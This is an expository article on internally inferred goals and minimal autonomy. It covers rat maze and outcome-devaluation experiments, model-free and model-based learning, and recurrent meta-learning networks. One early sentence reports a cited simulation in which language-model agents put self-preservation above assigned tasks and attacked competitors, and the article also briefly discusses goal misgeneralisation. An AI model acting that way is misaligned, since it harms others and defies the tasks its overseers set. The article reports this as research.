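# Internally inferred goals in learned agents, and what they show about minimal autonomy

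## What an internally inferred goal is, and what minimal autonomy would require

An internally inferred goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents or tracks internally, that it worked out from its history or training, and that organises its behaviour. Psychologists have looked for such goals in animals since the first half of the twentieth century. More recently, machine learning researchers have looked for them in trained neural networks, whose internals they can inspect.

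A thermostat has no internally inferred goal. It compares a room's temperature with a set-point and turns the heating on or off. Somebody else chose the set-point, and the device has only one way of reaching it. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat goes on closing the same switch. Rats are more resourceful. *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006) describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik let rats learn three paths of different lengths to one goal box. When a block closed the shortest path, the rats took the second shortest. When the block stood past the point where the second path rejoined the first, it closed both, and the rats went directly to the third.

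Those rats had already walked all three paths. *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946) describes a harder test, with paths the rats had not walked before. The rats first ran five times from a starting place to a food box along a path with several bends. The experimenters then blocked that path, removed the food box and offered a fan of new paths, twelve of them long. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the long path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Only 9% took either of the two paths nearest the one they had practised. A lamp stood behind the old food site, so the rats may simply have run towards the light. Tolman and colleagues answered that the light came from almost the same angle on the two paths beside the one the 19 rats chose, yet only five rats took those two paths. They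 thought the lamp served as a landmark. Later results are mixed. Singer and colleagues found that rats trained in a maze with plain arms picked the correct new path 49% of the time, which is chance. When the arms had distinctive linings during training, 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on the first test.

Engineers have a practical interest in the same kind of behaviour. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on software agents, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe name flexibility and robustness in changing, open worlds as the main advantages of autonomy, but warn that autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles. Another worry is that a machine may come to pursue an aim nobody chose for it. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier simulation in which agents built on language models, when resources ran short, could put self-preservation above their assigned tasks and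 even attack competitors.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the machines discussed here are trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is whatever it acts on. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. Reward is a number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to find the actions that bring the most reward over time. The quantity to maximise is usually written as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

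An episode is one run of a task, such as one attempt at a maze. Training consists of many episodes. During or after them, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Engineers often freeze the weights once training ends, so nothing the agent does afterwards alters them. A frozen network can still change its behaviour because its internal activity varies with what it observes. In a recurrent network, the activity at one step feeds into the next, so traces of earlier events persist. If a frozen recurrent network drops a failing strategy halfway through an episode, only its activity has changed, though its weights made that change possible.

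Reward is distinct from the agent's goal. It is part of the training process, and the agent may never receive it as an input or represent it at all. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare reinforcement learning with control systems such as thermostats. A controller measures how far the current state is from a target, whereas reinforcement learning evaluates a whole stretch of behaviour by its consequences, including delayed ones. In both cases, they note, someone outside the system sets the standard of success.

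Agents also differ in how they choose actions. A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. A model-based agent predicts where its actions will lead and plans accordingly. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) examines this difference using a maze with removable floor sections and a hidden goal that never moved. Nine rats navigated a physical version, 18 people used virtual reality, and simulated agents ran in software. All faced the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. When a gap cut the learned route, model-free agents tended to stay in the same region, and they often failed if the detour led away from the goal. Model-based agents generally chose better routes, but had to explore at length whenever a new layout made their model wrong.

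Rats and humans most closely resembled a third design, an agent with a "successor representation". This agent learns which places tend to lead to which others and combines that with separately learned rewards, without searching through possible routes. It best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. So an animal or a network that finds its way round an obstacle need not have planned the detour step by step.

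### Three ways for a goal to be internal

An agent can infer a goal within an episode from recent history. Suppose that food is in one of several places, that the place changes between episodes, and that no signal marks it. The agent has to try the places, remember what happened and return to the right one. If its weights are frozen, the network must represent the food's location in its activity, and that representation disappears when the activity resets at the end of the episode. The clearest example is the recurrent network that infers its task and switches strategy. Rats that act on an outcome's current value are a related case, although the connections in an animal's brain are never frozen, which makes activity and learning harder to separate.

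Training can also fix a goal in the weights, so that the agent pursues the same goal in every episode, whatever has happened recently. Reward does not settle which goal this will be. If the exit was at the right-hand end of every training maze, a policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads right would have earned the same reward, and only a maze with its exit elsewhere could distinguish them. An agent can therefore learn a different goal from the one rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, combines both kinds of goal. Its overall goal comes from training, but it forms a new plan for reaching that goal in each puzzle.

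The remaining possibility is that the agent generates the goal for itself. Luck and colleagues give a simple mechanism. Their agent has a set of motivations, each consisting of a kind (hunger, say, or curiosity), a strength, and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can vary. Hunger grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The strongest motivation, or any that passes a threshold, leads the agent to take up a goal that would relieve it. Greed, in their example, specifies no state of the world, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In machine learning the nearest relative is intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that the system computes from its own experience, such as how much its predictions have lately improved. The simulated animals that explore without external reward, the language models that choose which potion to learn and the language-model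 agents given no task all bear on goals of this sort. (The language model in a grid world serves mainly to try out methods of measurement.)

An agent of this kind generates goals "for itself" only in a limited sense. It generates the particular aim, but the source of its aims comes from outside, much as evolution gave the rat hunger. Luck and colleagues' agent retrieves its goals from a store of known ones, and its motivations are innate, which for a machine means that a designer put them there. If an agent runs on a formula for curiosity, someone wrote that formula too.

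Watching an agent's behaviour will not reveal which of these it has, or whether it has any. A long-standing result about inferring rewards from behaviour is that a reward of zero everywhere fits every possible agent, because it makes all actions equally good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the comic example of a rock that may have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The better studies of trained networks therefore examine the network's internal activity, using probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information, such as a destination, from that activity. An intervention deliberately changes the activity to test whether behaviour changes as predicted.

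### The three capacities

As a working definition, minimal autonomy means selecting among goals, changing strategy when one fails, and continuing to act without immediate reward or instruction.

A system that cannot select goals is a tool for a single purpose, however well it performs. Luck and colleagues observe that computational agents typically adopt a goal because outside conditions permit it, whereas an animal may respond differently to the same cue at different times, depending on its state. Selection matters for autonomy when something inside the agent affects which goal it selects. But even simple devices can select. A heating timer switches between day and night temperatures, and a random-number generator can pick from any list of options.

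Strategy switching distinguishes a goal from the route to it. *What does it mean to be an agent?* defines a goal as the end state that a process aims at and sustains, compensating when something disturbs it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, which discusses agentic AI, gives persistence under disturbance and the modification of one's actions as two classical criteria of directedness. If an agent only ever repeats one successful sequence of actions, there is no reason to think that the destination matters to it rather than just the sequence. However, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random after each bump also changes course after failing, and it will eventually get round a chair without any internal representation of the far side. It can also be hard to tell for quite a while whether an agent has given up on a route or on the goal itself.

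Minimal autonomy requires an agent to act without immediate feedback, because behaviour that stops as soon as the rewards or instructions do depended on them. Tolman and colleagues met this requirement by removing the food box before the test. But persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal. A clock also keeps running without feedback, and a familiar situation triggers a habit whatever the outcome is now worth. Telling habits from goal-directed action in rats takes tests designed for the purpose. For a frozen network, the requirement is even weaker if it means only that there is no training signal, since none reaches the network anyway. A more informative test is to see what the network does when its observations also contain no reward and no prompt.

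A programmer could write all three capacities by hand, using a list of aims, a fallback for each and a timer. This is partly why the interesting cases are learned agents, where nobody wrote the list. Whether a learned agent with all three capacities has agency in any stronger sense is still disputed.

### Three notions of autonomy

In much of the literature on software agents, autonomy means independence. An agent is autonomous to the extent that its internal state determines what it does, rather than the present stimulus or a command. This independence is measurable and comes in degrees. Luck and colleagues describe a scheme by Barber and Martin in which an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, an agent that shares decisions has less the more others take part, and an agent that only follows commands has none. Other researchers distinguish autonomy from the user, from the environment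 and from a group. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation of autonomy but object to equating the two, because someone who asks a colleague for help is still autonomous.

One framework defines autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals. In it, an object has attributes and abilities, and it becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's. A cup, for example, is an agent while it holds somebody's tea. This use of "agent" is much looser than the one in reinforcement learning. Agents can get goals from other agents, but those goals must start somewhere, so some agents must generate goals from their own motivations. Only these agents are autonomous, and autonomy in this sense does not come in degrees.

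The most demanding notion ties autonomy to self-maintenance. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for even a minimal agent. Individuality means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, without an observer having to define the boundary. Interactional asymmetry means the system modulates its exchange with the environment in a way the environment typically does not. Normativity means the system modulates this exchange according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by those norms.

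They write the asymmetry condition as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two equations, the agent and the environment act on each other symmetrically. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent alters p, a part of those conditions, over some stretch of time T. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a diver. Once in the air, a diver and a person who has slipped off the cliff obey the same physics, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing to falling. They then apply all three conditions to five cases.

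| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient to feed itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

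The tremor comes from the person but isn't governed by any norm of theirs. The warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the mother supplies it. The other two conditions require individuality because they can only be true of an individual.

Barandiaran and colleagues say outright that a system which merely optimises an externally fixed function should not count as a model of agency, and training by reward is optimisation of that kind. They still leave room for machines to be agents, because the self-sustaining organisation they require need not be biological; a network of habits that keep one another going might qualify. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use self-maintenance only to identify candidates for having a goal, as opposed to behaving as if they had one. Their test is whether a biological entity would survive and reproduce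 if someone moved it to a random spot in its normal environment. Many cells would, and a gene or an organ generally would not. They leave open which candidates really have goals.

Masumori and colleagues tried to build agents with the demanding kind of autonomy, in which an agent acts for its own continued existence. They distinguish this from automation, in which a system pursues tasks that humans define. They gave six language-model agents a budget and counted running out of it as death. None earned enough to keep going, and the researchers put them on an allowance of 15 dollars a day.

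"Minimal autonomy" has no standard definition. Luck and colleagues call autonomy "one of the most used but least operationalised words" in their field. Barandiaran and colleagues cite work that reserves "minimal autonomous agents" for chemical systems that maintain themselves by constraining their own boundaries, which would exclude every network trained by reward. Abel and colleagues doubt that better wording would end the disagreement. They restate the conditions of *Defining Agency* as four (a boundary, being the source of one's actions, a goal, and adaptation) and argue, without offering a formal proof, that each depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, a frozen policy adapts with every new observation if any change of output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if adaptation means responding differently to the same input.

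## Rats that act on what an outcome is worth now

A rat that runs quickly through a maze to a box of food may be heading for the food, or it may only have learned which way to turn at each junction. Stimulus-response theories, which were dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, explained such behaviour in the second way. According to these theories, an animal learns links between stimuli and responses, and reward strengthens those links.

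The psychologist Clark Hull gave the theory its most complete form. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) illustrates it with a hungry rat that hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. Eating reduces the rat's hunger, which strengthens the link between the tone and the press. After many repetitions, the rat presses automatically when it hears the tone, even if it is not very hungry. The link itself doesn't include the food, so the rat can press without representing food. Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation", and advised his readers to think of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot".

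Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what. A rat might learn, for example, that turning right at one junction brings it to another where it can turn left. Such expectations combine into what he later called a cognitive map, which the animal can use to work out a route it has never practised. Tolman also used the term for non-spatial maps, including people's maps of their relations with one another. Scholars dispute how literally he meant it. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychology has badly distorted the idea by treating it as an early theory of mental representation. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) agrees that the early Tolman was repairing behaviourism from within, but points out that he also wrote of an animal's "representation" of the probable results of its acts. Explaining the experiments requires only that the animal has learned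 what leads to what and can use this knowledge when its needs change.

### Learning without reward

In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave three groups of rats one trial a day in a maze. One group found food in the goal box every day, and another never did. The third found the box empty for ten days, then found food there every day from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* charts their errors over 17 days. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while the rats that never found food improved only a little. The third group did no better than the rats that never found food until day 12, when its errors dropped sharply after it had found food just once. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats now performed as well as those that had found food every day.

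If reward builds the links, one meal should have strengthened them only slightly. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten unrewarded days but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning. The never-fed rats did improve a little, so something other than food may have rewarded them, perhaps getting out of the maze. But such a weak reward would not explain the sudden change on day 12.

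*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a related experiment that used a lever instead of a maze. Thirsty rats learned to press the lever, some for plain water and others for a sodium solution. They had no shortage of salt at the time, so the sodium should have made no difference to them. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned sodium pressed more than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned what their presses produced, and they used that knowledge once they needed salt.

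Tolman's laboratory also tested the two theories against each other in a plus-shaped maze. In one task the food stayed in the same place while the rats started from opposite ends, so they had to learn a place. In the other task the food moved with the starting point, so the same turn was always correct. Rats learned the place task much faster, which seemed to support Tolman's theory, but other laboratories challenged the conclusion. According to Goodman's review, either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what the rat can see around the maze. Psychologists therefore needed a way to tell which kind of learning was controlling a given behaviour.

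Mazes are poorly suited to testing whether rats act on what an outcome is worth now. Dolan and Dayan explain that it is hard to control exactly which stimuli a moving animal encounters. Animals may also have special mechanisms for navigation, or may simply approach whatever they associate with food. A lever avoids much of this difficulty because the animal stays put and the experimenter decides what a press produces.

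### Making the food unattractive

Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on what an action leads to and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. A habit depends on neither, and persists because the action brought reward in the same situation before. During ordinary training, a rat presses the lever for food whether its behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. To tell which it is, an experimenter has to change the value of the food without letting the rat learn anything new about pressing, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

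In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) first taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in a second.

Adams and Dickinson then made the experimental rats averse to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the control rats averse to the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

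Both groups had eaten both foods and acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite or a bad experience in the laboratory would have affected them equally and cannot explain why the controls pressed more. Adams and Dickinson found in later sessions that the two aversions were about equally strong, which also rules out a weaker aversion in the controls as the explanation.

Researchers still use taste aversion for this purpose. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, each rat had 15 minutes with one food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. On another day it had the other food and a harmless saline injection. The rats went through this cycle five times, so illness followed only one of the foods.

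The test must take place without food. Otherwise, a rat that presses purely from habit could get a pellet that now disgusts it, and the bad experience would weaken the habit. After a few presses, the rat would slow down just as a goal-directed rat does. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one while no pellets came, but pressed less when presses earned pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the test with food would have wrongly concluded that the rats' pressing was goal-directed from the start.

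### A worked example

The difference between model-free and model-based choice makes the logic of the test precise. Suppose that a press brings food with probability 0.8 and that the food is worth 1.25 units to the animal. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

A model-free agent stores a single number Q, the value of pressing, and corrects it after every press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the value of what the press produced and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Over long training, Q settles near the average return, 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but the agent has no record of where that number came from.

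A model-based agent stores the probability and the value of the food separately. It multiplies them when it chooses, so it also arrives at 1. The two agents press equally often in training.

Now illness reduces the value of the food to 0 while the lever is absent. On the first test press, the model-free agent still has its stored value of 1, because it has not pressed the lever since the food lost its value. The model-based agent calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press.

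As the test goes on without food, even a model-free agent will gradually stop pressing. With a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value falls by a tenth with each press. If the model-based agent lowers its estimate of the probability at the same rate, the values are as follows.

| Agent | Is the food devalued? | Value of pressing at the first test press | Value after ten presses without food |
|---|---|---|---|
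| Model-free | Yes | 1 | 0.35 |
| Model-free | No | 1 | 0.35 |
| Model-based | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Model-based | No | 1 | 0.35 |

Both model-free agents reduce their pressing at the same rate, because the missing food is their only new information. Only model-based agents show a difference between the devalued and control groups, so that difference, rather than a fall in pressing alone, is the evidence that an agent acts on the food's current value. If food came during the test, the model-free agents would differ too. After one press that brought food, the stored value would fall to 0.9 for the agent with spoiled food and rise to 1.025 for the other.

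Dolan and Dayan explain that in tasks with several steps, a model-free agent corrects each prediction before the final outcome is known, using the reward it has just received plus its own prediction for the next step. A model-based agent instead searches a branching tree of possible actions and results. This lets it respond at once to a change in value, but the tree quickly becomes too large to search. An animal has good reason to have both methods, because stored model-free values take little computation to use but are slow to correct.

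In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues checked whether the two descriptions match in people. In their first experiment, 90 participants made choices that could earn gold or silver coins. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless to them. They then kept choosing without seeing the results. Participants whose earlier choices had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back when only worthless coins were on offer. The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference.

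An agent can pass the test without searching a tree of future actions. The successor-representation agent in the maze study by de Cothi and colleagues doesn't search this way, but it would also respond to devaluation immediately.

### Breaking the link between pressing and food

A goal-directed animal should also notice when its action stops making a difference. In contingency degradation, the experimenter keeps the food as attractive as before but also delivers it when the animal hasn't pressed. If food arrives with probability 0.8 whether or not the animal presses, pressing gains it nothing, so it should press less.

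Experimenters can degrade the link between one action and its outcome, and use a second action for comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that earned different foods. During degradation, one food also came without a press, while the other still required one. A rat that had become less hungry would press both levers less, whereas a rat that had learned what each lever did would mainly stop pressing the lever whose food came anyway.

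The two tests can also agree that a behavior is a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), rats did not press less when the experimenters degraded the link between pressing and food. After the experimenters made the food unattractive, the rats ate less of it, even in the test chamber, but still pressed as much as before.

### How practice produces habits

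The same rat can pass a devaluation test early in training and fail it later. Dolan and Dayan report that lever pressing usually starts out goal-directed and can become habitual with long practice, especially when there is one action, one food and an interval schedule. On such a schedule, only the first press after a certain time has passed produces food, so pressing faster brings little extra. They also describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people who had trained briefly responded less for a devalued food, but people who had trained extensively did not.

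Brain lesion studies support the idea that goal-directed and habitual behaviour depend on different processes. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remained goal-directed despite long training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum became habitual early. Careless or noisy responding alone would not easily explain why one lesion prevents habit and the other brings it on.

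However, practice does not always produce habits. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, note that animals trained on two actions with two different outcomes do not seem to form habits. Yet people form them in daily life, where they have far more than two options. Watson and colleagues also cite human studies in which extended training failed to produce habits.

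### What a failed test can mean

If pressing drops as soon as the food loses its value, that is good evidence that the food's value was helping to control the pressing. Failing the test is harder to interpret. Gillan and colleagues point out that the animal may have a strong habit, weak goal-directed control, or both. An animal can also fail because it is confused, or because it is trying out alternatives now that the lever has stopped working.

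Watson and colleagues also point out that experimenters infer a habit from the absence of a difference between groups, so a small or noisy experiment may miss a real difference and mistake goal-directed behavior for habit. Averages can lead to the opposite error. In a human study they cite, about a third of the participants responded much less for the devalued food, and two thirds responded almost equally for both foods. The average for the whole group still showed a significant effect, so a standard analysis would have classed everyone as goal-directed.

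A more basic objection is that an agent can plan and still fail the devaluation test. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, combine model-based planning with latent-cause inference, in which an animal sorts its experiences into groups and assumes that different rules apply in each. A rat might put getting sick from the food in one group and lever pressing in another, so when the lever comes back, it plans with the food's old value. Their theoretical model produced this insensitivity after overtraining without any model-free component. The simulated animals still refused the food when it was offered directly, which is the usual check that devaluation has worked. A rat that presses for food it would refuse to eat may therefore be planning with an outdated value.

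Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, offer another explanation. With practice, they argue, an animal joins separate actions into a chunk that it chooses and performs as a unit. The planner evaluates only what the whole chunk leads to, so it does not register when an outcome along the way loses its value. They cite a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons for a reward and finished the series even when the reward came partway through.

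They found signs of such chunks in 15 people doing a two-stage choice task. After a rewarded trial, participants who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when the first had led to a different state. The model-free account predicts that behaviour will be insensitive to devaluation wherever the outcome occurs, whereas this account predicts insensitivity only for outcomes that occur within a chunk. Dezfouli and colleagues also found that habitual behaviour in rodents could become goal-directed again during a long test without food, presumably because the chunks had broken up into separate actions.

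Watson and colleagues describe another proposal, by Miller, that habits come from repetition alone and do not involve value. On that view, model-free learning is not a theory of habit, because the agent still chooses the action with the highest stored value. The proposal has little direct experimental support so far.

### From rats to trained networks

Devaluation experiments established that rats, at least before heavy training, can act on a representation of a particular outcome and its current value. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, call devaluation a "litmus test" for goal-directed choice, but they use other evidence to show that animals know how actions cause outcomes. Some of it comes from mazes like Tolman's, and some from recordings of place cells, brain cells that are active when a rat is in a particular location. Before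 a rat chose between two routes, the cells for one route became active and then those for the other, as if the rat were considering each in turn.

In terms of minimal autonomy, the salt-deprived rats come closest to selecting a goal, because a change in their own bodies altered which outcome they worked for. They also kept pressing the lever for a while without reward. Neither they nor Adams and Dickinson's rats had to find a new strategy, so the lever experiments did not test whether they could.

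Researchers who study machines face the same ambiguity as Adams and Dickinson, because an agent can earn high reward in training through either goals or habits. Reinforcement learning gave both fields a common mathematical language for this distinction, and Daw and colleagues drew on it to design a two-step choice task for people that was later useful for studying recurrent networks. The general method is to find a change to which goal-directed and habitual agents would respond differently, and to observe the agent's choices before it can learn from the change.

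The devaluation test used on rats does not work on a frozen network that receives no information about reward, because the network would fail however well it planned. Researchers instead have to change something the network can observe, such as the position of a goal, or alter its internal activity directly, much as the lesion experiments altered rats' brains.

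## A recurrent network that works out its task and switches strategy

A frozen network can respond to a change in reward if it observes the reward. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on thousands of related tasks. At each step, the network received its previous action, the reward that followed and any other observations. They then froze its weights and gave it new tasks, and it still improved within each one.

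This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning process produces another. The outer process is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights. The inner process takes place in the network's activity and can finish within a few steps. Each episode brings a new task, so the network has to work out afresh what it is facing. Its choice at step t can depend on the whole episode so far:

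H_t = (x₀, a₀, r₀, x₁, a₁, r₁, …, x_t)

Here x is what the network observed, a what it did and r the reward it got.

The simplest tasks were two-armed bandits, in which each of two levers, or arms, gives a reward with its own probability. Wang and colleagues drew the two probabilities at random for each episode and let the network make 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this task. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical network may do worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

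The trained network could also give up immediate reward to get information. In another task, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward identified the arm that gave 5. A first pull on one of the ten arms would earn 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. The network pulled the eleventh arm first, then used its four remaining pulls on the arm that gave 5.

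### Inferring which arm is good

Suppose that one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that the agent doesn't know which is which. It faces one of two possible tasks, "arm A is good" or "arm B is good", and the odds start at 1:1. Bayes' rule gives the update after each pull:

new odds = old odds × P(result if A is good) / P(result if B is good)

A reward from arm A has probability 0.8 if A is good and 0.2 if B is good, so it multiplies the odds for A by four. Two rewards raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1. An unrewarded pull of A divides them by four, since 0.2/0.8 is a quarter. Three unrewarded pulls in a row then lower the odds to 4:1, 1:1 and finally 1:4, when the agent should switch to B.

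The agent does not need to do this arithmetic. As long as it keeps pulling A, the odds are four to the power of the number of rewards minus the number of failures. A running tally of that difference is therefore enough, and a recurrent network can hold a tally in its activity.

The tally changes too slowly if the arms can swap. After ten rewards in a row, the odds for A are about a million to one, and it would take eleven failures to change the agent's choice. An agent that knows about swaps should trust old evidence less. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a swap before each pull. If p is the probability that A was good on the last pull, the probability that it is good now is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is closer to a half than p is. The agent makes this correction first and then applies Bayes' rule to the new result.

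| Result of pulling A | Odds for A if the arms never swap | Odds for A with a 10% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Reward | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| Reward | 16:1 | 11.4:1 |
| Nothing | 4:1 | 1.3:1 |
| Nothing | 1:1 | 1:3.3 |
| Nothing | 1:4 | 1:10 |

The choice now changes after the second failure instead of the third. This holds even after a long run of rewards, because the possibility of a swap keeps the odds from rising above about 27:1. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports a similar result for a task with probabilities of 75% and 25% and occasional reversals. Among rules that switch after a fixed number of failures in a row, switching after two earned the most. The 37 participants came close to following that rule and picked the better option on about 72% of trials.

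### What the network's memory holds

An agent that cannot see which task it is in can do no better than to assign a probability to each possible task and act on that belief. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) gives the agent a separate network to estimate the belief. Wang and colleagues' network has no such component, so if it represents such a belief, it must have learned to do so in training.

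*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) tested this by wiping the network's memory partway through a task and giving it a label for the current task instead. If the memory had held anything else useful, the label should not have been able to replace it. The results suggested that the memory held a belief about the current task.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared networks with ideal Bayesian agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandits simple enough that the best solution is known. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. The researchers then fitted a mapping from each network's internal states to those of the ideal agent, which for a bandit are the counts of successes and failures on each arm. The mapped states produced nearly the right outputs. Mapping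 in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks kept details that the ideal agent discards. For example, an ideal agent predicting coin flips treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, but a network may store them differently.

A match between states is weak evidence on its own. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated fairly well, because a large random network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity. Mikulik and colleagues therefore also relied on the match in outputs.

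*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, examined a network's activity during a task in which one of two cues led to reward and the cues sometimes swapped roles without warning. The activity formed two clusters, one for each cue being the rewarded one. After a single result that revealed a reversal, the activity at the start of the next trial had moved to the other cluster. The network's prediction for the other cue also changed, although the network had not yet seen that cue since the reversal. An agent that only adjusted the value of whatever it had just tried would have needed to try both cues to update both predictions.

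The inner learning also varied in speed with the task. Wang and colleagues alternated stable periods with volatile ones, in which the better arm changed every 25 pulls. The frozen network gave recent results more weight during volatile periods, as people do. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

### The two-step task

In the bandit, the reward depends directly on the action. Daw and colleagues' two-step task adds a state between the action and the reward, so an agent can learn either which action preceded a reward or which state the reward came from. A trial begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 usually leads to state A and action 2 usually leads to state B, but each sometimes leads to the other state. The agent then gets a reward with a probability that depends on the state it has reached.

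In the original version, according to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the usual transition happened 70% of the time, each state offered a further choice, and the reward probabilities drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. Wang and colleagues' 2018 version followed a version made for rats, in which the usual transition happened 80% of the time and there was no second choice. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial.

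Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based agents. Suppose the agent chooses action 1, lands in B, where that action rarely leads, and gets a reward. A model-free agent becomes more likely to repeat action 1 because it came before the reward. A model-based agent assigns B a higher value and tends to switch to action 2, which usually leads there.

| Last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
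|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze the weights and tested them on 300 more episodes. The networks showed the model-based pattern, as rats had in an experiment by Miller and colleagues. For one network, the researchers calculated reward prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual reward. These errors closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89). After the researchers removed the part the planning algorithm explained, model-free errors predicted almost none of the rest.

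A model-free algorithm had trained the weights, yet the network's behaviour looked like planning. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in a simpler version in 2016, but they did not conclude that the network planned. They wrote that a model-free system with a suitable way of representing its situation could behave the same way, and added, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

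### Is the switch only a fixed rule?

Their suspicion came from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), in which Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated several agents on a simplified two-step task. One agent used the last result as a cue and learned fixed responses such as "after a reward in A, choose action 1" and "after a reward in B, choose action 2". Another estimated which state was currently the good one and had a fixed response to each estimate. Both looked model-based in the usual analysis, though neither worked out where an action would lead. Even an ordinary model-free agent could seem to plan in the simplified task if the analysis ignored how good its choices already were when each trial began.

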